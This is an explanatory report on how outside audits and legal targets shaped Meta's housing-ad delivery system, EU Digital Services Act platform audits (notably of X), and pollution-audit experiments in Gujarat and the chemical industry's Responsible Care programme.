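An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta decides which of those people see it. Whenever there is room for an ad on someone's screen, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. An ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality (Imana, Shen and colleagues, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf.

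Suppose a landlord wants to reach men and women equally, and Meta bids $1 per click for the ad. Meta's software estimates that 3 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 3 cents in an auction for a woman and 2 cents in an auction for a man. If the best rival ad is always worth 2.5 cents, the landlord's ad reaches only women. Real estimates vary from person to person, so the skew is usually less extreme. It can arise even if the software has no data on anyone's sex, because men and women may differ in other behaviour that it uses to predict clicks.

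### What the settlement required

The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Meta with housing discrimination in 2019. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed and trivial for a company of its size.

The more demanding terms of the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using a tool that found people similar to a housing advertiser's existing customers. Meta also had to give the government 30 days to object before offering housing advertisers any new targeting option. Most importantly, it had to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make the people who see a housing ad more closely match the people eligible to see it in sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

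The settlement left the size of the reduction to further negotiation. If the two sides had failed to agree on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case. After a short extension, they reached agreement on January 9, 2023, keeping the settlement in force until June 27, 2026.

### How the system measures and reduces a skew

Meta first calculates a baseline from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads, so if 500 eligible men saw 10 ads each and 500 eligible women saw 20 each, it is one-third men and two-thirds women.

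Once the ad is running, Meta compares this baseline with the ad's impressions, which count each time the ad is shown to a person. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates this from surnames and postal areas. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The difference between the two distributions is the ad's "variance", which is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares:

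| | White | African American | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of the ad's impressions | 66% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Difference (points) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In this invented example, the variance is (6 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 2 = 7 per cent. Seven of every 100 impressions would have to move from white and "other" users to African American and Hispanic users for the ad to match its baseline.

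Meta's system then adjusts the bids. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid for a man by 1.3 raises the ad's value from 2 cents to 2.6 cents, enough to beat the rival. The software that chooses the adjustment receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the person, but not the person's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. Meta repeats the measurement and adjustment while the ad runs, but doesn't tell the advertiser what it changed or what the change cost.

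### Targets and results

The settlement's targets apply to "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 5 or 10 per cent. The Justice Department (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court on behalf of both sides. They rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed at the December level. The last column gives the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

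| Ads and maximum variance | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | From December 31, 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race/ethnicity, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race/ethnicity, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
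| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race/ethnicity, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race/ethnicity, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta therefore met all eight targets in that period, by 3.4 to 8 percentage points. The margins are hard to interpret because the letter gives no coverage figures from before Meta introduced the system. Meta had also shared its test results with the government every month while they negotiated, so the targets may reflect what Meta already knew it could achieve.

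### What Guidehouse could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's figures for each four-month period. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, but the government had to consent. The settlement also ruled out any reviewer that either side had already consulted on the case.

Guidehouse first invented a set of 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, had Meta run them through parts of its measurement process, and compared Meta's results with its own. This test could reveal mistakes in how Meta sampled users, estimated race or added up impressions. Guidehouse then recalculated the variance and coverage from Meta's real totals for each ad. Its results matched Meta's to the first decimal place on all eight measures.

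The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Guidehouse and Meta started from the same totals. If Meta had miscounted the impressions that went to Hispanic users, Guidehouse would have repeated the error. Imana and colleagues point out that the firm could not examine Meta's internal data and did not run its own ads. The settlement did entitle Guidehouse to any information it needed to verify the targets, and disputes could go to the court as a last resort. But it gave the firm no comparable right to information on other questions, such as what the system cost advertisers.

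Within these limits, Guidehouse tested some of Meta's choices carefully. Meta assigned users to a racial or ethnic group only if the estimated probability was at least 50 per cent. Guidehouse tried 60 per cent on the invented data, and coverage rose at one threshold and fell at the other, by about two points or less. It also identified real ads with unusually small samples or inconsistent counts and assumed that all of them had failed. The result closest to its target, for race at the 10 per cent threshold, fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target of 80.1.

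Guidehouse's standard for sample size was too loose. It treated 385 eligible users as sufficient because the margin of error is then about five percentage points, but an error that large could by itself push an ad over the 5 per cent threshold. This mattered little in practice because Meta normally aimed for 6,000 users, and for more than 99.9 per cent of ads it got at least three-quarters of the number it had requested. A sample of 4,500, three-quarters of 6,000, has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

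The public can read five Guidehouse reports, published between June 2023 and October 2024, through the Justice Department's web page on the case. They include the method and overall results but not the data for individual ads, so readers cannot repeat the calculation. They cover 20 months, about half the time the targets were in force. The page was last updated in January 2025, so the lack of later reports doesn't show that the reviews stopped.

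### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each of six ads twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance. They chose ads that they expected Meta to deliver unevenly or that carried a risk of discrimination.

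The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their location, so the researchers arranged the audiences to let them infer race from location. The two copies of each ad went to separate audiences so the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, each tested separately for race and sex and repeated three times, made 36 pairs.

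The system clearly reduced differences by race. All 18 ads in the race tests had a variance above 10 per cent without the system, but with it all 18 were below 10 per cent and 15 were below 5. Differences by sex were already much smaller, with 15 of the 18 ads in those tests below 5 per cent without the system.

These figures depend on a partly circular estimate. Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. Those ads were bound to match that estimate on average, so the test can't show that Meta used the right baseline. But individual ads could still have fallen far from the average, so the similar mixes of people reached by ads for hair products and golf are good evidence that the system works as Meta describes.

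Imana and colleagues also measured reach and cost, which were not measured under the settlement. With the system on, an ad reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. A likely reason is that the system bids more for people the ad would otherwise miss and passes up some it could have reached cheaply.

### How an ad can meet the target and miss the aim

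The settlement was meant to give people fairer access to housing opportunities. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it promised a system that "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery", but the targets are much weaker than that. They allow 19 per cent of the larger ads to have a variance by race of more than 10 per cent, and set no limit on how skewed those ads can be.

The variance also counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad for a home that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the baseline is half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman.

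A second weakness is that every ad counts equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. If Meta exempted the largest 19 per cent of the ads, 79 per cent of all impressions would go uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, and the slightly better results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions do not suggest it. Guidehouse could have checked, because Meta gave it the number of impressions for each ad.

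A platform can also lower the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other. The hair-product ad normally went mostly to Black users and to women. In four of the ad's six tests, the system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. If this happened with a housing ad, access would be more equal, but fewer people in both groups would see the ad.

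Some of this cost seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of the tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could use its own estimates to split budgets for them. The researchers present this as evidence that better methods exist, not as a finished replacement, since equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions.

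Even a perfect result would not correct for the advertiser's own choices. If a landlord uploads a list of past tenants who are nearly all white, the eligible audience is nearly all white too, and an ad whose viewers match that audience has a variance close to zero.

### Audit, target or court

An earlier settlement helps show what made Meta change. In 2019, Meta settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance. It agreed to limit the targeting options for housing ads and to modify its tool for finding similar audiences, but the settlement set no numerical target for who ended up in those audiences. Imana and colleagues report that researchers later found the modified tool still produced demographically biased audiences, so the legal agreement was evidently not enough on its own.

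The other comparison involves ads for jobs and credit, to which Meta voluntarily extended the new system. No court order set targets for these ads and Guidehouse did not review them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label:

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

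The system had far less effect on ads for which Meta had no binding target. The test used one ad and three audiences, and technical differences might explain part of the gap. The test also can't show how much the target, the review and the court oversight each contributed, because housing ads were subject to all three and the other ads to none.

The comparisons suggest that the binding numerical targets accounted for most of the change in Meta's ad delivery, and that they were binding because a court could enforce them. If Meta had missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the government could eventually have asked the judge to impose a remedy. It apparently never needed to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reproduces the court's list of filings as of November 2025, whose last entry is the judge's approval of the targets in January 2023.

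There is less evidence that Guidehouse's review changed anything. None of the six observations in its October 2024 report altered its conclusion, and the report doesn't describe any repair to the system resulting from the review. The review may still have discouraged Meta from reporting careless or flattering figures, but the reports wouldn't show that. Earlier outside tests probably mattered more, because journalists and academics had shown for years that Meta's ads could reach people unequally. But *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's own account, describes the system as the product of several years of consultation, so the lawsuit may have sped up a change that Meta was already considering and made it a firmer commitment.

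### After June 2026

The settlement's term ended on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties obtained an extension, Meta's duties to run the system and report on it ended that day, as did the court's power to enforce them. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the system for housing ads or whether anyone still checks the results.

Meta has some legal reason to keep limiting skew in its ad delivery even without the settlement. The government gave up its claims over Meta's conduct from before the settlement took effect, but its promise not to bring related cases lasted only as long as the agreement. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so a return to skewed delivery could lead to a new lawsuit.

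Outsiders could check without Meta's help whether the system still works. The 36 pairs of ads cost at most $1,440 to run, and the researchers published their data. If an ad with the housing label now reaches the same mix of people as an identical ad without it, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

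## Annual audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Meta's settlement gave Guidehouse numerical targets to check. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have a harder job because they must judge whether a platform meets dozens of duties written in general terms, such as assessing risks "diligently". The platforms must publish the results, and the reports now form the largest public record of consultants auditing companies' algorithms.

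### Who audits whom

The annual audits apply only to online platforms and search engines designated as "very large" by the European Commission, which enforces this part of the law. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists services from Meta, Google, X, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com among those designated. In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. They have until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore cover roughly 2027.

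Under Article 37 of the DSA, each platform hires and pays its own auditor. The audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the platform itself must verify the auditor's competence and independence. FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, declared that none of the staff it assigned had worked on X's affairs in the previous 12 months. This declaration is narrower than the law requires, because the restriction applies to the whole firm.

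The auditor works to reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, and rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. For any rating short of positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to respond in an "audit implementation report". If it refuses a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures.

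### X's recommender systems in 2024 and 2025

A recommender system chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. The DSA requires platforms to set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, explain which criteria matter most and why, and let users switch easily between any options they offer. Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which makes predictions from the user's personal data.

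FTI examined X's compliance with these duties for the year to August 2024. Its team, which included machine-learning specialists, used public web pages, X's written answers, internal documents and interviews. FTI's report, *Independent Audit* (2024), records a negative opinion on how X explained the criteria. X had published some information on a separate policy page, but FTI found it neither clear nor complete and recommended that X describe the criteria and the relative importance of each parameter in its terms.

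FTI gave a positive opinion on the duty to set out the recommender systems' main parameters in the terms, although it wrote in its summary that X's terms "do not adequately represent or explain" them. It also found that every recommender system except the one for conversations had an option without profiling. X added the missing option shortly before the audit ended, too late for FTI to test it properly, and FTI rated this duty positive with comments. The audit may have prompted the addition, but FTI doesn't say so.

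X responded to other recommendations in different ways. According to its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), it fixed a help page that had made it hard for EU users to find the form for reporting illegal content, and supplied links to the new versions, so the fix can be clearly traced to the audit finding. When FTI asked X to describe its moderation tools in its terms, X planned to describe them in a help article that the terms link to, although FTI had complained that the information was already scattered across links. X refused to change how it enforces its rules on accounts with many followers, arguing that these accounts pose greater risks and that context matters.

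In 2025 X hired a different auditor, the accounting firm BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) contains no negative opinion on any recommender duty. X may have improved its explanations, but the two audits also used different methods. FTI followed guidelines from ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, while BDO used ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard. BDO's report also states that X is responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks where the law needs them.

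Other platforms' results improved too. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 13 to 25 per cent of opinions on recommender duties were negative in 2024, depending on the duty, and none were in 2025. But KPMG also found that many platforms still gave too little detail about how their systems weight different parameters. FTI had treated much the same weakness at X as a failure, so some of the improvement may reflect more lenient auditing.

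### Results from the first three rounds

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits in 2024. Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the following year. KPMG's analysis gives these results for the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
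| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions provide little information because a single failure makes them negative. If a platform had 60 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative opinion on each, it would get a negative overall opinion about 98 per cent of the time. The number of negative overall opinions in 2024 is also uncertain. *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reported 18 instead of 16, probably because it included the two services that KPMG later counted as having no overall opinion.

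The opinions on individual duties are more informative, but KPMG's percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This can make compliance look better when it hasn't changed. Suppose auditors give 72 positive opinions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If they reach no conclusion on five of those 11 duties the next year, the negative share falls from 11 to 6 per cent and the positive share rises from 72 to 76. Something similar happened at X, where FTI gave negative opinions on deceptive design and on two duties concerning risk, and BDO later reached no conclusion on any of the three.

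Wikipedia's and Stripchat's auditors gave one opinion on each article of the law. To make the reports comparable, KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so a single failure could count several times. This may partly explain why Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of any platform in 2025. KPMG also inferred three platforms' overall opinions because their auditors had not stated them. KPMG audits platforms too, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. Percentages from different firms' analyses are comparable only if the firms divide the law into obligations in the same way.

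The third round is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed it on December 1, when some platforms had not yet published their documents, so there are no comparable totals. Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which gives auditors a firmer standard than the law's call for "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

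### Duties that auditors declined to judge

In 2024, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, both citing open Commission investigations. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), Holznagel objects that Article 37 makes no exception for open investigations, and that EY itself reported Facebook's full cooperation. FTI nevertheless reached conclusions about X on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

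Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the accounting firms' coordinated position to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. He suggests that the firms also worry about legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion on researchers' access to public data for 24 per cent of the services KPMG counted, and none on the assessment of risks to society for 18 per cent. Zalando's auditor said it lacked enough evidence on some duties, so some gaps had causes other than an investigation.

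BDO withheld conclusions on ten of X's duties for the same reason and called its overall opinion "negative". This is odd because the rule it quotes reserves an overall negative for audits with at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had none. EY had the same problem with Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and issued no overall opinion. A reader comparing only the overall opinions would think X had done worse than Facebook, but the opinions differ only in how the auditors labelled the same difficulty.

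BDO's report covers 75 requirements, but BDO did not test all of them in operation. Besides the ten under investigation, X reported no relevant events for 14, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures for those. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X's report of no such case in ten months is surprising for a platform with at least 45 million European users, and an auditor could usefully have tested it.

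### X's audits and the Commission's findings

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) covers three matters that FTI had also judged.

| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, September 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
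| Searchable and reliable archive of ads | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
| Required contents of the archive | Positive | No conclusion | Content of ads missing |
| Researchers' access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both faulted X for deceptive design, but for different reasons. FTI criticised X in its summary for having no established process to find manipulative features. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which X sells even though users had long taken it to mean that Twitter had verified an account. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports the Commission's view that this exposed people to scams such as impersonation. X could have set up the review process that FTI recommended and still kept selling the checkmark.

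FTI and the Commission disagreed most clearly about X's ad archive, which lets outsiders see who paid for an ad and whom it targeted. FTI found the archive impractical to search and suggested improvements, but accepted that it contained the required information. The Commission relied partly on a study of ads shown to 151 X users in France. The researcher looked for 250 randomly chosen ads in the archive's search results and found 58 per cent of them. In a larger sample from major advertisers, 5,768 of 11,045 ads appeared (52 per cent). X cited a Mozilla Foundation study in its defence, but the Commission did not consider it comparable with the French study, given the latter's method and large sample.

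Even the smaller sample has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap this large. An auditor could have run a similar test, probably more easily, because X has records of the ads it shows.

FTI and the Commission also noticed problems with the same download, a list of posts that users had marked as commercial. FTI recommended deleting old entries to make the file smaller. The Commission found that the version X published in November 2023 repeated every entry 57 times. The Commission also tested the archive's programming interface, which should let researchers retrieve data automatically, and found that it still didn't work in February 2025. FTI's summary doesn't mention the interface.

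The widest disagreement was over researchers' access to data. FTI gave X a fully positive opinion, but the Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, put unnecessary obstacles in the application process and forbidden researchers to collect public data independently. FTI's summary discusses a separate procedure, in which regulators ask a platform to share data with approved researchers, and notes that nobody had yet used it. The summary does not cover researchers who had applied directly to X for public data.

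The dates don't explain these differences. The ads in the French study ran between September 2023 and April 2024, within the August 2023 to August 2024 period that FTI audited. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings on all three matters on July 12, 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished. Different criteria explain part of the disagreement about the archive, because FTI treated poor searching as an inconvenience and the Commission treated it as a breach. But whether the archive contained the ads was a factual question that had to be answered by testing it.

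X cited the audit's favourable conclusions in its defence, but the Commission still found a breach and fined X. X's Irish company planned to challenge the decision in court, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*.

One platform is too few to tell how often auditors and the Commission disagree, and there are few other cases to compare because auditors so often decline to judge the duties under investigation. In 2024, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of four services. One was AliExpress, which the Commission has since fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

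### Who writes the criteria

Holznagel's most serious criticism is that EY mostly copied its criteria for auditing Facebook from the text of the law, adding Meta's own definitions of vague terms where Meta had supplied them. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours, and it began suspending repeat offenders at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block.

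These definitions are useful to outsiders, who could not see them before, but they make audit opinions hard to compare. A platform that promises an answer within 24 hours and takes 48 would fail its own test, while one that allows itself 72 hours and takes 70 would pass, even though its users wait longer.

Vague criteria can also lead an auditor to miss a problem. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember a user's choice to turn off profiling in their recommender systems. EY did not mention this. It had not specified whether the law requires platforms to remember the choice, so it had no criterion by which to fail them.

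Auditors have several replies. EY considers interpreting ambiguous terms to be management's responsibility. KPMG points to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the duties on risk and wants more guidance. The auditors have a point, because a law that requires "reasonable" measures leaves a great deal open, and the detailed audit rules tell auditors to draw on the platform's benchmarks. They are also right that they cannot see the Commission's evidence. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) says that the Commission generally presumes that such evidence should stay confidential. According to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026), the Commission did not publish even the X decision until May 2026, months after a US congressional committee had released it.

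These replies justify caution about close legal questions, but not accepting the platform's definition without challenge. An auditor could state its own reading, apply it, and report how the result would change under the platform's. The Commission could then correct an unreasonable interpretation.

EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, because algorithms can behave inconsistently and contain bias. Holznagel replies that these are reasons to test the algorithms. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who studied how selected audits handled three duties involving algorithms, note that little is known about whether such audits effectively ensure compliance.

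### After a negative opinion

The audits have produced some traceable repairs, such as X's help page, but platforms have resisted more demanding recommendations. FTI criticised X for not assessing how its recommender systems contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content. Albert reports that X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the open investigation, legal uncertainty and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, whose industry group advised against judging those risk duties. Albert sees this as a way to escape an inconvenient auditor. The timing supports him, but X's motive is unproven, and he acknowledges that some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically.

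Some failures have become more common. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to appeal. The share of audit opinions on this obligation that were negative rose from 15 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025. Four platforms were audited for the first time in 2025, but they are too few to account for the whole increase.

Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor but did not follow its advice. FTI rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected the argument and gave Pornhub the same rating. An auditor can do little more than repeat its opinion. The Commission, however, can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according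 to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

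## Pollution and chemical-safety audits tested against measured outcomes

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA, as do companies that buy an attestation that they follow the NIST framework. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may approve its claims without proper scrutiny, but they found little evidence on whether other ways of paying auditors work better.

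Some of the best evidence on the effects of audits comes from studies of factories. Researchers have compared the pollution released by factories in an audit or certification scheme with the pollution released by similar factories outside it. Few AI audits have had a comparison group, and fewer still have had an outcome that everyone measures the same way.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

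Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. However, the plant chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

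Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them that the existing reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

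The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the usual one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | A random 20 per cent of readings |
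| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

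Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself 73 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the colleges' readings. A figure slightly under the limit is convenient to invent because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

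Under the usual system, auditors reported that nearly 85 per cent of readings across all the pollutants met the limits, while the colleges found that 56 per cent did. So about 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat checks.

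Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at the plants where it had the new incentives. So the possibility that better auditors signed up for the new system does not explain the result.

### The fall in emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution sampled at plants in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations and accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

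Biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water measures, tracks how much a discharge depletes the oxygen in a river. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre (standard deviation 203), and the legal limit was 30. If it fell by the average amount for water pollutants, it would drop by about 60 milligrams per litre, a large improvement that would still leave a typical plant far above the limit. The share of readings that met the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

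The improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This makes the estimate somewhat sensitive to a few plants under the usual system that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall in emissions shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

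The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time for readings under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to clean up than they gave other plants.

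Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to see how people adapt, for example whether auditors and the staff who check them start colluding.

### Why the changes came as a package

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and repeat checks together. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether any would have worked alone. Testing every combination of the four would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small are unlikely to give reliable estimates.

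The researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business, even if someone occasionally repeats the readings. An auditor assigned by lottery but paid less than the laboratory tests cost still has a reason to make up the results.

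The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but it was not randomly assigned, so another change at the start of the second year could be responsible.

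The Gujarat experiment supports a reform in which the client controls neither the choice of auditor nor the fee, and someone else regularly checks the auditor's work. It does not prove that having someone other than the client pay auditors is enough to make them honest.

### Responsible Care without an outside check

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. It later added compulsory certification, so Responsible Care offers the closest available comparison of a voluntary programme with and without an outside check.

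The programme initially resembled today's frontier safety frameworks. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

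King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether joining the programme led members to pollute less. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of listed chemicals to which factories must report their emissions whether or not they are members. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. The data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect.

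Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. This is the opposite of the usual worry about voluntary schemes, that only well-run companies join. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had the most to gain from the protection of the scheme's good reputation.

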